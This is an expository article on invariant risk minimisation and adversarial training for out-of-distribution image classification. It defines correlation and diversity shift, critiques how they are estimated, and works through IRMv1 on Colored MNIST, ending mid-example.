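# Invariant risk minimisation and adversarial training for out-of-distribution generalisation under correlation shift and diversity shift

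## The problem of predicting in a new domain

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict well on data whose distribution differs from that of its training data. Models often lack this ability. A system that reads medical images accurately at one hospital may fail at another because the patients, slide staining and scanners differ. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and adversarial training are two proposed remedies. IRM looks for features whose link to the label is the same in every source of training data. Adversarial training feeds the model inputs altered to raise its error. Research on the two methods developed separately, but Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argued that they are closely related and that combining them keeps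 the strengths of both.

Labelled data come from several sources, such as photographs, sketches or one hospital's slides, and each source is called a domain (many papers write "environment"). Domain $e$ has its own probability distribution $D_e$ over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$. The model trains on samples from a handful of domains and must then predict labels in a test domain that contributed nothing to training, not even unlabelled inputs. (If unlabelled test inputs are available, the task is domain adaptation, which is easier.) A method must therefore assume something about what the test domain shares with the others. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) stresses that methods differ in what they assume, and that nobody can test the assumption in advance.

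Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training: pool all the data and minimise the average loss. With several domains the objective is a sum,

$$\min_f \sum_{e} R^e(f), \qquad R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_e}\,\ell(f(x),y),$$

where $f$ is the model, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $R^e(f)$, the risk, is the expected loss in domain $e$. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, write the actual goal differently, as a low value of $\max_e R^e(f)$ over a much larger set of domains that includes ones nobody has sampled. A model can do very well on the sum and terribly on the maximum. Still, ERM is the baseline for everything that follows, and specialised methods often fail to beat it.

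### Invariant and spurious features

Arjovsky and colleagues use the example of cows and camels to explain how ERM goes wrong. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert. A network can get a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will then misclassify an ordinary cow on a sandy beach. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in every domain. The landscape is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but need not do so elsewhere.

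Pooling the data hides the difference in stability between a cow's shape and its background. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass is strong in both, but its strength varies, which is evidence that the link is unreliable. Shuffling the two collections together removes that evidence. The evidence could also be missing from the start if both countries had 80% of their cows on grass. The background would then look as stable as the shape, and no method that compares domains could use stability to tell them apart.

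Arjovsky and colleagues also give a small regression example. A variable $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 = \text{noise}(\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \text{noise}(\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}(1),$$

with the variance of each Gaussian noise term in brackets. The training domains differ only in $\sigma^2$, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other. A least-squares fit of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives the coefficient 1 in both. A fit on both variables gives $X_1$ the weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, so $X_2$ gets about 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. ERM leans on $X_2$ for a good reason, since in these domains $X_2$ is nearly a copy of $Y$. But an effect of $Y$ is not bound to stay a copy of it. If some intervention in the test domain sets $X_2$ to a million, the ERM prediction goes with it, and the rule "predict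 $X_1$" is unharmed.

For images, Xin and colleagues treat the foreground object as the invariant feature and the background as the spurious one. This is reasonable for most photographs, but it rests on an assumption about which labels people want, and the pixels alone don't determine whether that assumption is correct.

### The datasets

Test domains can differ from training domains in how a familiar feature relates to the label (correlation shift) or in having unfamiliar features (diversity shift). The seven image datasets that recur in the experiments fall into two groups, one for each kind of shift.

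The main change in Colored MNIST, NICO and CelebA is in how a familiar feature relates to the label. The version of NICO used here follows the design of Colored MNIST, but its spurious feature is the background of a real photograph instead of colour.

- **Colored MNIST.** Arjovsky and colleagues took MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and labelled the digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, then coloured each image red or green so that colour agrees with the label for 80% of images in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.
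- **NICO.** The task is to tell animals from vehicles. In the version that Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, built, the first training domain has 400 vehicles and 10 animals on snow, while the test domain has 10 vehicles and 90 animals there. Beaches follow the same pattern, and forest and grass the opposite one.
- **CelebA.** The task is to tell from a photograph of a celebrity's face whether the hair is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. The first training domain of Ye and colleagues has 11,671 blond women and 462 blond men. Their test domain has 362 people in each combination, so the correlation vanishes there and does not reverse.

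The other four datasets mainly bring in unfamiliar features.

- **PACS** has 9,991 images of seven classes of objects and creatures, as photographs, art, cartoons and sketches.
- **OfficeHome** has 15,588 images in 65 classes, and its domains are art, clip art, product pictures and real photographs.
- **Terra Incognita** has 24,788 photographs of wild animals from camera traps at four locations.
- **Camelyon17** has 455,954 patches of tissue slides from five hospitals, in two classes.

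On PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, experimenters usually hold out each domain in turn and average the results.

### Choosing a model without seeing the test domain

Every method has hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or a penalty weight, that someone must set outside the training procedure. Usually, one trains many models with different settings and keeps the one that scores best on held-out validation data. In OOD generalisation, it is not obvious where the validation data should come from.

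Training-domain validation pools held-out data from each training domain and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. A real user would have the data for this, but the method assumes that training and test data follow similar distributions. Test-domain validation keeps the model with the highest accuracy on a sample from the test domain, which a real user would not have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this scheme an "oracle" and do not accept it as valid benchmarking. They limit its use of test data by checking each model only at the end of training. Separate OOD validation uses a further domain that matches neither the training domains nor the test domain, in the hope that a model that performs well on one new distribution will perform well on another.

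The choice of validation data matters most when a spurious feature raises training accuracy, as in Colored MNIST. A model that uses only colour scores about 85% on held-out training data, the average of 80% and 90% in the two training domains. A model that uses only the digit can score at most 75%, because a quarter of the labels are flipped. Training-domain validation therefore selects the colour model, which scores 10% in the test domain.

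Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found exactly this. For each method, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings, trained a network with each, and applied the different validation schemes to the same runs. They repeated the study three times, and their ± figures are standard errors over the repeats.

| Test accuracy where the colours reverse | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0 ± 0.0% | 10.1 ± 0.2% |
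| Test-domain validation | 30.0 ± 0.3% | 65.2 ± 0.8% |

So the search did produce IRM networks that mostly ignored colour, but training-domain validation did not select them. Neither row alone is a safe basis for judging IRM, since the top row makes it look useless and the bottom row makes it look like a near-solution. Selecting on the test domain triples even ERM's score, though the resulting 30% is still well below chance.

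The gap is usually smaller on datasets without a planted correlation. In the later conference version of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) report that ERM reaches 66.5 ± 0.3% accuracy on OfficeHome with training-domain validation and 66.4 ± 0.5% with test-domain validation. On PACS it reaches 85.5 ± 0.2% and 86.7 ± 0.3%, respectively. The gap is larger on Terra Incognita, at 46.1 ± 1.8% and 53.0 ± 0.3%, so the problem is not confined to datasets with a planted correlation.

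Researchers have not agreed on which data to use for model selection. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) attributes much of the drop in published results under training-domain validation to spurious correlations in the validation set. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that oracle selection favours methods with more settings to tune, since each setting is another way to fit the test data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps training-domain validation to avoid using test information, but acknowledges that it may not be the best way to select models. Separate OOD validation seems a sensible compromise. In NICO, it can expose a model that relies only on the background, because the validation domain has 50 images of each class on each background and such a model scores 50%. But it requires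 a labelled domain in which the correlation is already broken, and anyone who has one might prefer to train on it.

Ye and colleagues use training-domain validation for PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, separate OOD validation for Camelyon17 and NICO, and test-domain validation for Colored MNIST and CelebA. Their accuracies on the last two datasets are therefore oracle figures.

### Adversarial perturbations, and a confusing name

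An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, computed to make the model's loss on $x+\delta$ as large as possible. The change must satisfy $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$ for a chosen norm and radius $\varepsilon$. With $p=\infty$, no pixel value can change by more than $\varepsilon$; with $p=2$, the Euclidean length of the whole change can't exceed $\varepsilon$. The usual method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, rather than the weights as in ordinary training. It then moves $\delta$ a step in the direction that raises the loss, and shrinks $\delta$ back to the permitted radius if the step went too far.

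Perturbations too small for a person to notice can make a network give a wrong answer with very high confidence. A linear model shows how this can happen. If the score is $w \cdot x$, changing every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that sum has 150,528 terms, so many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Adversarial training generates such perturbations during training and updates the weights on the perturbed inputs, keeping the original labels.

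Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN), which Ganin and colleagues proposed in 2016, use a second network as the adversary. This network, a domain classifier, is trained to identify each example's domain from the features that the main network computes. The main network is trained to predict the label while making the domain classifier fail. If this works, the features have the same distribution in every training domain. Unlike adversarial training, DANN does not perturb inputs and has no radius $\varepsilon$. The hybrid that Xin and colleagues propose has a confusingly similar name, "domain-wise adversarial training", but it does perturb inputs.

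DANN also differs from IRM in that it equalises the distribution of the features across domains, whereas IRM equalises the relation between the features and the label. In the regression example above, the spread of $X_1$ changes between domains, so a method that requires matching distributions would discard $X_1$, even though it is the only variable worth keeping.

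## Two kinds of shift and how they are measured

In the example of cows and camels, a cow on a beach is a case of correlation shift, because the training photographs contained sand, but behind the camels. A pencil sketch of a cow is a case of diversity shift, because the training photographs contained no pencil lines. Ye and colleagues defined a measure of each shift that ranges from 0 to 1, and published a procedure for estimating both from labelled data.

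### The definitions

The definitions start from a causal graph with two sets of hidden features, the invariant features $Z_1$ and all other features $Z_2$. Together they produce the input $X$, but only $Z_1$ determines the label $Y$. The graph has no arrow from $Y$ to $Z_2$, so it only loosely fits Colored MNIST, where the probability of each digit's colour depends on its label. This mismatch doesn't affect the definitions, because their formulas use only probabilities.

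Write $p$ for the training distribution and $q$ for the test distribution. Ye and colleagues assume that each label has the same frequency in both (reweighting the examples can arrange this) and that the same labelling rule holds in both. Any value $z$ of an invariant feature then satisfies

$$p(z)\,q(z)\neq 0 \quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid z)=q(y\mid z)\ \text{ for every label } y.$$

In words, the value occurs in both domains and has the same relation to the label in both. A troublesome value in $Z_2$ breaks at least one of these conditions. The definitions split $Z_2$ by whether the value occurs in both domains:

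$$\mathcal S=\{z\in Z_2 : p(z)\,q(z)=0\},\qquad \mathcal T=\{z\in Z_2 : p(z)\,q(z)\neq 0\}.$$

Diversity shift is an integral over $\mathcal S$, and correlation shift is an integral over $\mathcal T$:

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

On $\mathcal S$ one of the two densities is zero, so $|p-q|$ equals the other. $D_{\text{div}}$ is therefore the average of the share of training data with feature values that never occur in the test domain and the share of test data with values that never occur in training. If all the training images are photographs and half the test images are sketches, $D_{\text{div}}$ is 0.25. The formula is symmetric, which is a little odd, because training a model on equal numbers of photographs, paintings and cartoons and testing it only on photographs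 gives a diversity shift of 1/3, although nothing in the test domain is new to the model.

In $D_{\text{cor}}$, the sum over $y$ measures how much the label probabilities for a given feature value differ between the two domains. Multiplied by ½, it ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1 (entirely different labels). The square root is the geometric mean of the two densities, and it gives little weight to values that are rare in either domain. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas would be viable. Since $\mathcal S$ and $\mathcal T$ divide up the same probability, the two shifts add up to at most 1.

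### A worked example

Take Colored MNIST with a single training domain, and suppose that red and green are equally common everywhere. Colour agrees with the label for 10% of the training digits and 90% of the test digits. Both colours occur in both domains, so $\mathcal S$ is empty and $D_{\text{div}}=0$. For a red digit, the probability of the "red" class is 0.1 in training and 0.9 in the test domain, and the probability of the other class is 0.9 and 0.1. The sum over labels is thus 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. Green gives the same sum, and each colour has weight $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}=0.5$, so

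$$D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\,(0.5\times1.6+0.5\times1.6)=0.8.$$

In this setting $D_{\text{cor}}$ is the difference between the two agreement rates, so it is easy to check the estimates Ye and colleagues obtained from images. They kept the training rate at 0.1, varied the test rate and averaged over five runs.

| Agreement rate in the test domain | Exact $D_{\text{cor}}$ | Estimated $D_{\text{cor}}$ |
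|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.67 ± 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.34 ± 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.18 ± 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |

The comparison depends on the meaning of the rates, which Ye and colleagues write as $\rho$ and call "correlation coefficients" without defining them further. If $\rho$ were an ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient, values of 0.1 and 0.9 would correspond to agreement rates of 0.55 and 0.95, and the exact column would contain 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The estimates are far above those values, so $\rho$ is almost certainly the agreement rate. If so, the estimator ranks the shifts correctly but underestimates the nonzero ones by 10% to 20%.

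### How the estimator works

Real datasets don't list their spurious features, so the estimator has to learn features from the data. It works in four steps.

1. Train a network to tell the domains apart, using equal numbers of examples from each and balancing the labels. One part of the network reduces each image to eight numbers, its features. The other part takes those features and the label, and predicts which domain the image came from.
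2. Scale the features to zero mean and unit variance, and estimate their density in each domain. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a small Gaussian bump on every data point and averaging the bumps. The same method gives a density for each label separately, from which Bayes' theorem recovers $p(y\mid z)=p(y)\,p(z\mid y)/p(z)$.
3. Draw 10,000 points from the density of the pooled features. A point counts towards diversity shift if either domain's density there is below $10^{-12}$, and towards correlation shift if both densities exceed $5\times10^{-4}$.
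4. Replace each integral by an average over the sampled points (Monte Carlo integration). Dividing each point's contribution by the pooled density corrects for the fact that dense regions supply more points.

The network in step 1 is meant to find features that differ between domains, alone or in combination with the label. Assuming unlimited data, Ye and colleagues prove that the network can reach the best possible accuracy only if the joint density of the features and label differs between the two domains wherever the density of the inputs does.

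To check that the estimator separates the two shifts, they added a third colour, blue, at low intensity in training and high intensity in the test domain, and kept the red–green agreement rate at 0.1 in both. Estimated diversity shift rose from 0.00 ± 0.00 to 0.93 ± 0.01, while correlation shift stayed at 0.00 ± 0.00. Single-number measures did worse. The earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, rose only from 0.06 ± 0.00 to 0.08 ± 0.01 as the colours went from no shift to near-reversal. The Non-i.i.d. Index rose from 0.39 ± 0.02 to 1.40 ± 0.06 over the same change, but it also jumped to 10.76 ± 0.43 when blue appeared, and a single index can't show which kind of shift caused the increase.

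The blue experiment also shows how much the estimated diversity shift depends on the thresholds. The intensity of blue follows a Gaussian truncated to the range from 0 to 1, centred on 0 in training and on 1 in the test domain, with standard deviation 0.1 in both. Both densities are positive over the whole range, though each is extremely small far from its centre. By the strict definition, $\mathcal S$ is therefore empty and the diversity shift is 0. The estimate is 0.93 only because the procedure treats very small densities as zero. That is probably what anyone would want here, but it makes the thresholds part of the definition of diversity shift in practice.

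The threshold for correlation shift is more worrying. Eight independent Gaussian features with unit variance have a peak joint density of only $6.4\times10^{-4}$, so a cut-off of $5\times10^{-4}$ would exclude nearly all such data. Points where the lower of the two densities falls between the two thresholds count towards neither shift. The estimator can therefore detect correlation shift only where the features form tight clusters, as they evidently do for red and green digits. On more varied images, an estimate of 0.00 could mean that there is no correlation shift, or that the features are too spread out for their density to reach the cut-off.

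The estimates also depend on the choice of network. On Colored MNIST, the average estimate of correlation shift over five data splits is 0.79 with the smallest network that Ye and colleagues tried and 0.64 with ResNet-18, a standard image network. They report no significant difference between networks and give a p-value of 0.66 for this pair. That p-value matches a t-test that pools the correlation estimates with the diversity estimates, which are all close to zero and inflate the variance. A t-test on the correlation estimates alone gives a p-value below 0.01. Training length also affects the estimates. With EfficientNet-b0, another image network, the five estimates range from 0.16 to 0.77 after 500 epochs and from 0.82 to 0.98 after 4,000, although no two domains of the standard dataset have an exact correlation shift above 0.8. One run of a larger EfficientNet on PACS gave a diversity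 shift of 2.68, although the maximum possible value is 1.

### Where the datasets fall

Ye and colleagues applied the estimator to the seven datasets in their benchmark and to four others. One is DomainNet, a large collection of images in several styles. The other three are alternative test sets for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-A contains photographs that people selected because a network misclassified them, ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-V2 contains new images collected by following ImageNet's original procedure. The figures are means and standard errors over five runs.

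| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 ± 0.02 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 ± 0.80 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.13 |
| CelebA | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.29 ± 0.04 |
| NICO | 0.11 ± 0.06 | 0.24 ± 0.08 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.06 ± 0.05 |
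| ImageNet-R | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.49 ± 0.10 |

Most datasets lie near one axis or the other, so benchmarks are sorted into two groups. This matters because methods that beat ERM on one group usually fail to beat it on the other. For several datasets, though, the measurements only weakly support the grouping. Camelyon17's diversity shift estimate is above the maximum of 1, and its standard error is nearly as large. NICO's two figures differ by 0.13, not much more than their combined standard error of 0.10.

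NICO belongs in the correlation group because of how Ye and colleagues built it, and their counts of images allow a better check than the estimator does. With the two training domains pooled, 30 of the 820 images on snow show animals, against 90 of 100 in the test domain. The other three backgrounds have equally large gaps. If background is the spurious feature, the formula gives a correlation shift of 0.86, more than three times the estimate. The same calculation gives 0.75 for Colored MNIST and 0.44 for CelebA, where the estimates are 0.55 and 0.29. So the estimator puts NICO last of the three when it should come first. It finds the right kind of shift, but its sizes are not comparable across datasets. (Ye and colleagues themselves warn against reading the size of a shift as the difficulty of a dataset.)

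ImageNet-V2 is the most surprising entry, because its photographs look just like those in ImageNet, yet networks do worse on them for reasons researchers don't fully understand. Its estimated correlation shift of 0.49 would put it level with Colored MNIST, where the experimenters reversed a correlation on purpose. Ye and colleagues think this partly explains the drop in accuracy. But the result seems best treated as a hint, because they don't identify the spurious feature and the estimate may be too high. ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, so if the estimator used every class separately, each class density for the test domain would rest on about ten points in eight dimensions. Noise in such densities raises the estimate, because absolute differences can't cancel out.

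The estimated diversity shift for ImageNet-R is surprisingly low, at 0.06. The dataset consists of renditions, so one would expect it to resemble PACS, where a change of style produces a diversity shift of 0.81. ImageNet itself contains some drawings and paintings, which could explain part of the gap, but another part may come from the estimator.

### Cases that strain the distinction

A test domain can have both shifts at once, and the diversity shift can then lower the measured correlation shift. Suppose half the test digits in the worked example are turned blue, and the rest keep the same relation between colour and label. Diversity shift becomes 0.25. Correlation shift falls from 0.8 to 0.57, because red and green are now less common in the test domain and the square root gives them less weight. A model that relies on colour is still just as wrong about the red and green digits, though.

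A feature value that is rare in training but not absent is harder to handle. Suppose that 1% of the training images are sketches and 99% are photographs, and that the proportions reverse in the test domain. Both styles occur in both domains, so $D_{\text{div}}=0$. If style is also unrelated to the label in both, $D_{\text{cor}}=0$ as well. But if the sketches are removed from training and the photographs from the test domain, $D_{\text{div}}$ jumps to 1. A network that has seen a few sketches is probably not much better prepared than one that has seen none, and neither measure reflects this. With estimated densities the jump is less abrupt, but where it happens depends on the threshold and the width of the Gaussians.

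The definitions also require spurious features to be separated from invariant ones, which a learned representation does not guarantee. In a version of Colored MNIST without label noise, for example, a network's features might record both the digit and its colour. Every combination of digit and colour occurs in both domains, and the digit always determines the label, so both shifts are zero when calculated on the combined features, even if the relation between colour and label has reversed. Ye and colleagues argue that invariant features cannot harm the estimate because they add nothing to either integral. This is true of an invariant feature on its own but not of one mixed with a spurious feature. Their domain classifier receives the label directly, so encoding the digit again in the features helps little, which makes such mixing less likely but does not rule it out.

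Ye and colleagues suggest estimating the shift and then choosing an algorithm to suit it, but the estimator needs labelled data from the test domain, which by assumption are unavailable during training. Comparing the training domains with each other instead would reveal the right kind of shift in Colored MNIST but badly understate its size, because the agreement rates in the two training domains differ by only 0.1, while the test domain differs from them by 0.7 and 0.8. The two measures are therefore more useful for describing a benchmark than for choosing an algorithm.

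### Other ways of classifying shift

Covariate shift, an older term, means that the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. If the same labelling rule holds in both domains, as Ye and colleagues assume, then diversity shift and correlation shift are both covariate shift at the level of whole images. A green "7" is a "7" in every domain, and only the number of green sevens changes. The two kinds of shift differ at the level of a single feature, because correlation shift changes the probability of a label given the colour green.

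Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, describe diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. By the formulas above, diversity shift looks more like a special case, since a covariate shift that only changes the proportions of photographs and sketches leaves diversity shift at zero. Dimitriadis et al. describe correlation shift as a latent shift, meaning that a hidden variable drives both the label and some of the features.

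Wiles and colleagues proposed a similar scheme at about the same time as Ye and colleagues, with three kinds of shift: spurious correlation, low-data drift and unseen data shift. Ye and colleagues consider it very similar to their own and its findings mostly consistent with theirs, but note that it has no formula for the size of a shift. Spurious correlation corresponds to correlation shift, and unseen data shift to diversity shift. Low-data drift has no counterpart in Ye and colleagues' scheme. It covers the case of the 1% of sketches, so the scheme of Wiles and colleagues describes that case better.

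Later work has not settled on one vocabulary. *NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate measures of covariate shift and concept shift, which is a change in the relation between input and label. *COUNTS* (2025), a benchmark for object detectors and multimodal language models, tests spurious correlations separately from covariate shift and from label shift, the change in label frequencies that Ye and colleagues remove by reweighting. *InfoBound* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls any change of domain a covariate shift and contrasts it with semantic shift, where the test data include classes the model has never seen. Nanyang Ye co-wrote both *InfoBound* and OoD-Bench, so usage varies even within one research group.

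Shifts also vary in degree, but a dataset usually has one fixed split and so only one amount of shift. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* varies the amount and finds that networks that are robust at one degree of shift may not be at another. A result on PACS, where the diversity shift is a change of style, may therefore not hold when that change is milder or more severe.

### OoDBench+ and a recent use

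An extended version of the benchmark, OoDBench+, appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* in March 2026 and keeps the division into diversity and correlation shift. Dimitriadis and colleagues adopted that division for tables of numbers, where it is harder to picture than in images, but studied only diversity shift. They removed connected regions from the interior of regression datasets, trained models on the remaining data and tested them on the missing region. They used an evolutionary search to choose each region so that a simple model trained on the remaining data would predict it as badly as possible.

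They then compared a spline-based model with LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees, on 22 datasets. They measured how much $R^2$, the share of variance a model explains, fell between ordinary test data and the missing region. On average, it fell by 0.247 less for the spline model, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048 to 0.488. Two datasets account for over 60% of the total difference, so the spline model's advantage on a typical dataset is smaller than this average.

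Dimitriadis and colleagues used the drop in $R^2$ as a stand-in for the size of the shift in these regions and did not calculate $D_{\text{div}}$. This mixes up how different the test data are with how hard they are to predict, which Ye and colleagues keep separate. In 12 of the 40 datasets from which they managed to cut a region, both models still had an $R^2$ above 0.5 on the missing region. The data there may have been entirely new to the models and still easy to predict from the surrounding data.

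## Invariant risk minimisation and why it can handle correlation shift

IRM brings an idea from causal statistics to neural networks. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) wanted to identify the causes of a variable $Y$ from data gathered under different conditions, or domains. A prediction based on the causes of $Y$ should work equally well in every domain, provided that nobody interferes with $Y$ itself, but a prediction based on other variables can go badly wrong. Their method, invariant causal prediction, collects every model whose predictions are equally accurate in all domains, and this collection includes the causal model with high probability. In practice, it fits a regression on each subset of the input variables and tests whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in every domain.

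This test fails on the earlier regression example, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The regression on $X_1$ gives the same rule in both domains, but the test rejects it because the error variance is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that tolerates a change in noise and works on images. An input with $n$ variables has $2^n$ subsets, far too many to search when the variables are pixels. Pixels are also the wrong variables to choose from, because whether an animal is a cow does not depend on any single pixel.

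### The two-level problem

IRM learns its own variables. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction. IRM looks for the pair that solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } e.$$

The constraint contains one inner problem per domain, which is to find the best classifier for that domain with $\Phi$ held fixed. A pair $(\Phi, w)$ satisfies the constraint if $w$ does as well as the best classifier in every domain, and the outer problem picks the pair with the lowest total risk among those that do. Suppose $\Phi$ records only the background of a photograph. The best classifier for a country where 90% of cows stand on grass predicts "cow" from grass with more confidence than the best one for a country where 80% do,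 so no single $w$ is optimal in both. If $\Phi$ records the animal's shape, one classifier can be optimal everywhere. The outer problem matters because useless representations can also satisfy the constraint. For example, if $\Phi$ outputs zero for every input and the classes are equally common in every domain, the same constant guess is optimal in all of them.

For squared error and cross-entropy, the usual losses, the constraint is equivalent to

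$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]=\mathbb{E}[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

for every pair of training domains and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both. With two classes, this expectation is just the probability of one class. The learned features must therefore have zero correlation shift between the training domains, by the formula of Ye and colleagues. That is why IRM can handle correlation shift: it rejects features whose relation to the label has already changed during training. The condition places no demand on feature values that occur in only one domain, so IRM has no direct remedy for diversity shift.

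### From the constraint to IRMv1

Solving the two-level problem exactly would mean refitting a classifier in every domain each time $\Phi$ changed. Arjovsky and colleagues instead replaced the constraint with a penalty $\lambda\,\mathbb{D}(w,\Phi,e)$, where $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far $w$ is from optimal in domain $e$ and the hyperparameter $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the risk.

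The squared distance between $w$ and the domain's own best classifier works badly as $\mathbb{D}$, although it is the obvious choice. In the regression example, suppose the features are $(X_1, cX_2)$ and the classifier is $w=(1,0)$. The penalty should push $c$ towards zero, where the representation drops the spurious variable $X_2$. In the domain with $\sigma^2=10$, however, the best weights are about $(0.09,\ 0.91/c)$, because a classifier can offset a smaller feature with a larger weight. The squared distance is 1.65 at $c=1$, 83 at $c=0.1$ and 8,265 at $c=0.01$, then drops to 0 at $c=0$, so gradient descent would move $c$ away from zero.

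The trouble comes from the matrix inversion in the least-squares formula, so Arjovsky and colleagues undid it. Their replacement measures how badly $w$ violates the equations that define the optimum:

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w,\Phi,e)=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^{\top}]\,w-\mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)Y^e]\,\big\|^2.$$

In the same domain this equals $100c^2$, which is smooth and has its minimum at $c=0$. The expression inside the norm is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$. The gradient is zero at an optimal classifier, so $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ measures the slope of the risk at $w$.

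A loophole remains. Multiplying the features by a small number $\gamma$ and dividing $w$ by $\gamma$ leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the gradient by a factor of $\gamma$. A model could therefore remove almost all of its penalty without becoming any more invariant. Fixing $w$ in advance closes the loophole at no cost in flexibility, since $\Phi$ can absorb any rescaling or other invertible change of the features. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the fixed classifier can even be the number 1. $\Phi$ then outputs the prediction itself, and the objective becomes IRMv1:

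$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

Here $w$ is a dummy scale factor that multiplies the model's outputs. It stays at 1, and training changes only $\Phi$. The gradient shows whether larger or smaller outputs would lower the risk in domain $e$. With a logistic loss, a negative gradient means that the model is underconfident in that domain, and a positive gradient means that it is overconfident. A large penalty means that the model's confidence is wrong in at least one domain.

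Squaring a gradient estimated from a small batch would count sampling noise as a violation. The published code therefore estimates the gradient on two separate batches and multiplies the results, which gives an unbiased estimate of the squared gradient.

IRMv1 is a weaker test than the original constraint. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) state this formally in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*: every predictor that satisfies the full constraint also satisfies the version with a scalar classifier, but some predictors satisfy only the scalar version, which causes some of IRM's failures.

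### A worked example

Kamath and colleagues study a version of Colored MNIST with only two bits of input, one for the digit's shape and one for its colour. This set-up is small enough to work through IRMv1 by hand. The label and both features take the values −1 and +1. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain. Colour agrees with it 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The two features are independent given the label.

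Start with models that use a single feature, multiplied by a weight $v$, with a logistic loss. Write $\sigma(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$ for the model's confidence that the feature agrees with the label. In a domain where it really agrees at rate $a$,

$$R(v)=a\ln(1+e^{-v})+(1-a)\ln(1+e^{v}),\qquad \nabla_{w\mid w=1}R(wv)=v\,(\sigma(v)-a).$$

The best weight is $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, where confidence equals the true rate and the gradient vanishes.

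| | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Best weight where colour agrees at 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Best weight where colour agrees at 0.8 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
| Best weight on the pooled data | 1.73 | 1.10 |
| Gradients at the pooled weight | −0.087 and +0.087 | 0 and 0 |
| Summed risk | 0.845 | 1.125 |
| Summed penalty, before multiplying by λ | 0.015 | 0 |
| Accuracy in the test domain | 10% | 75% |

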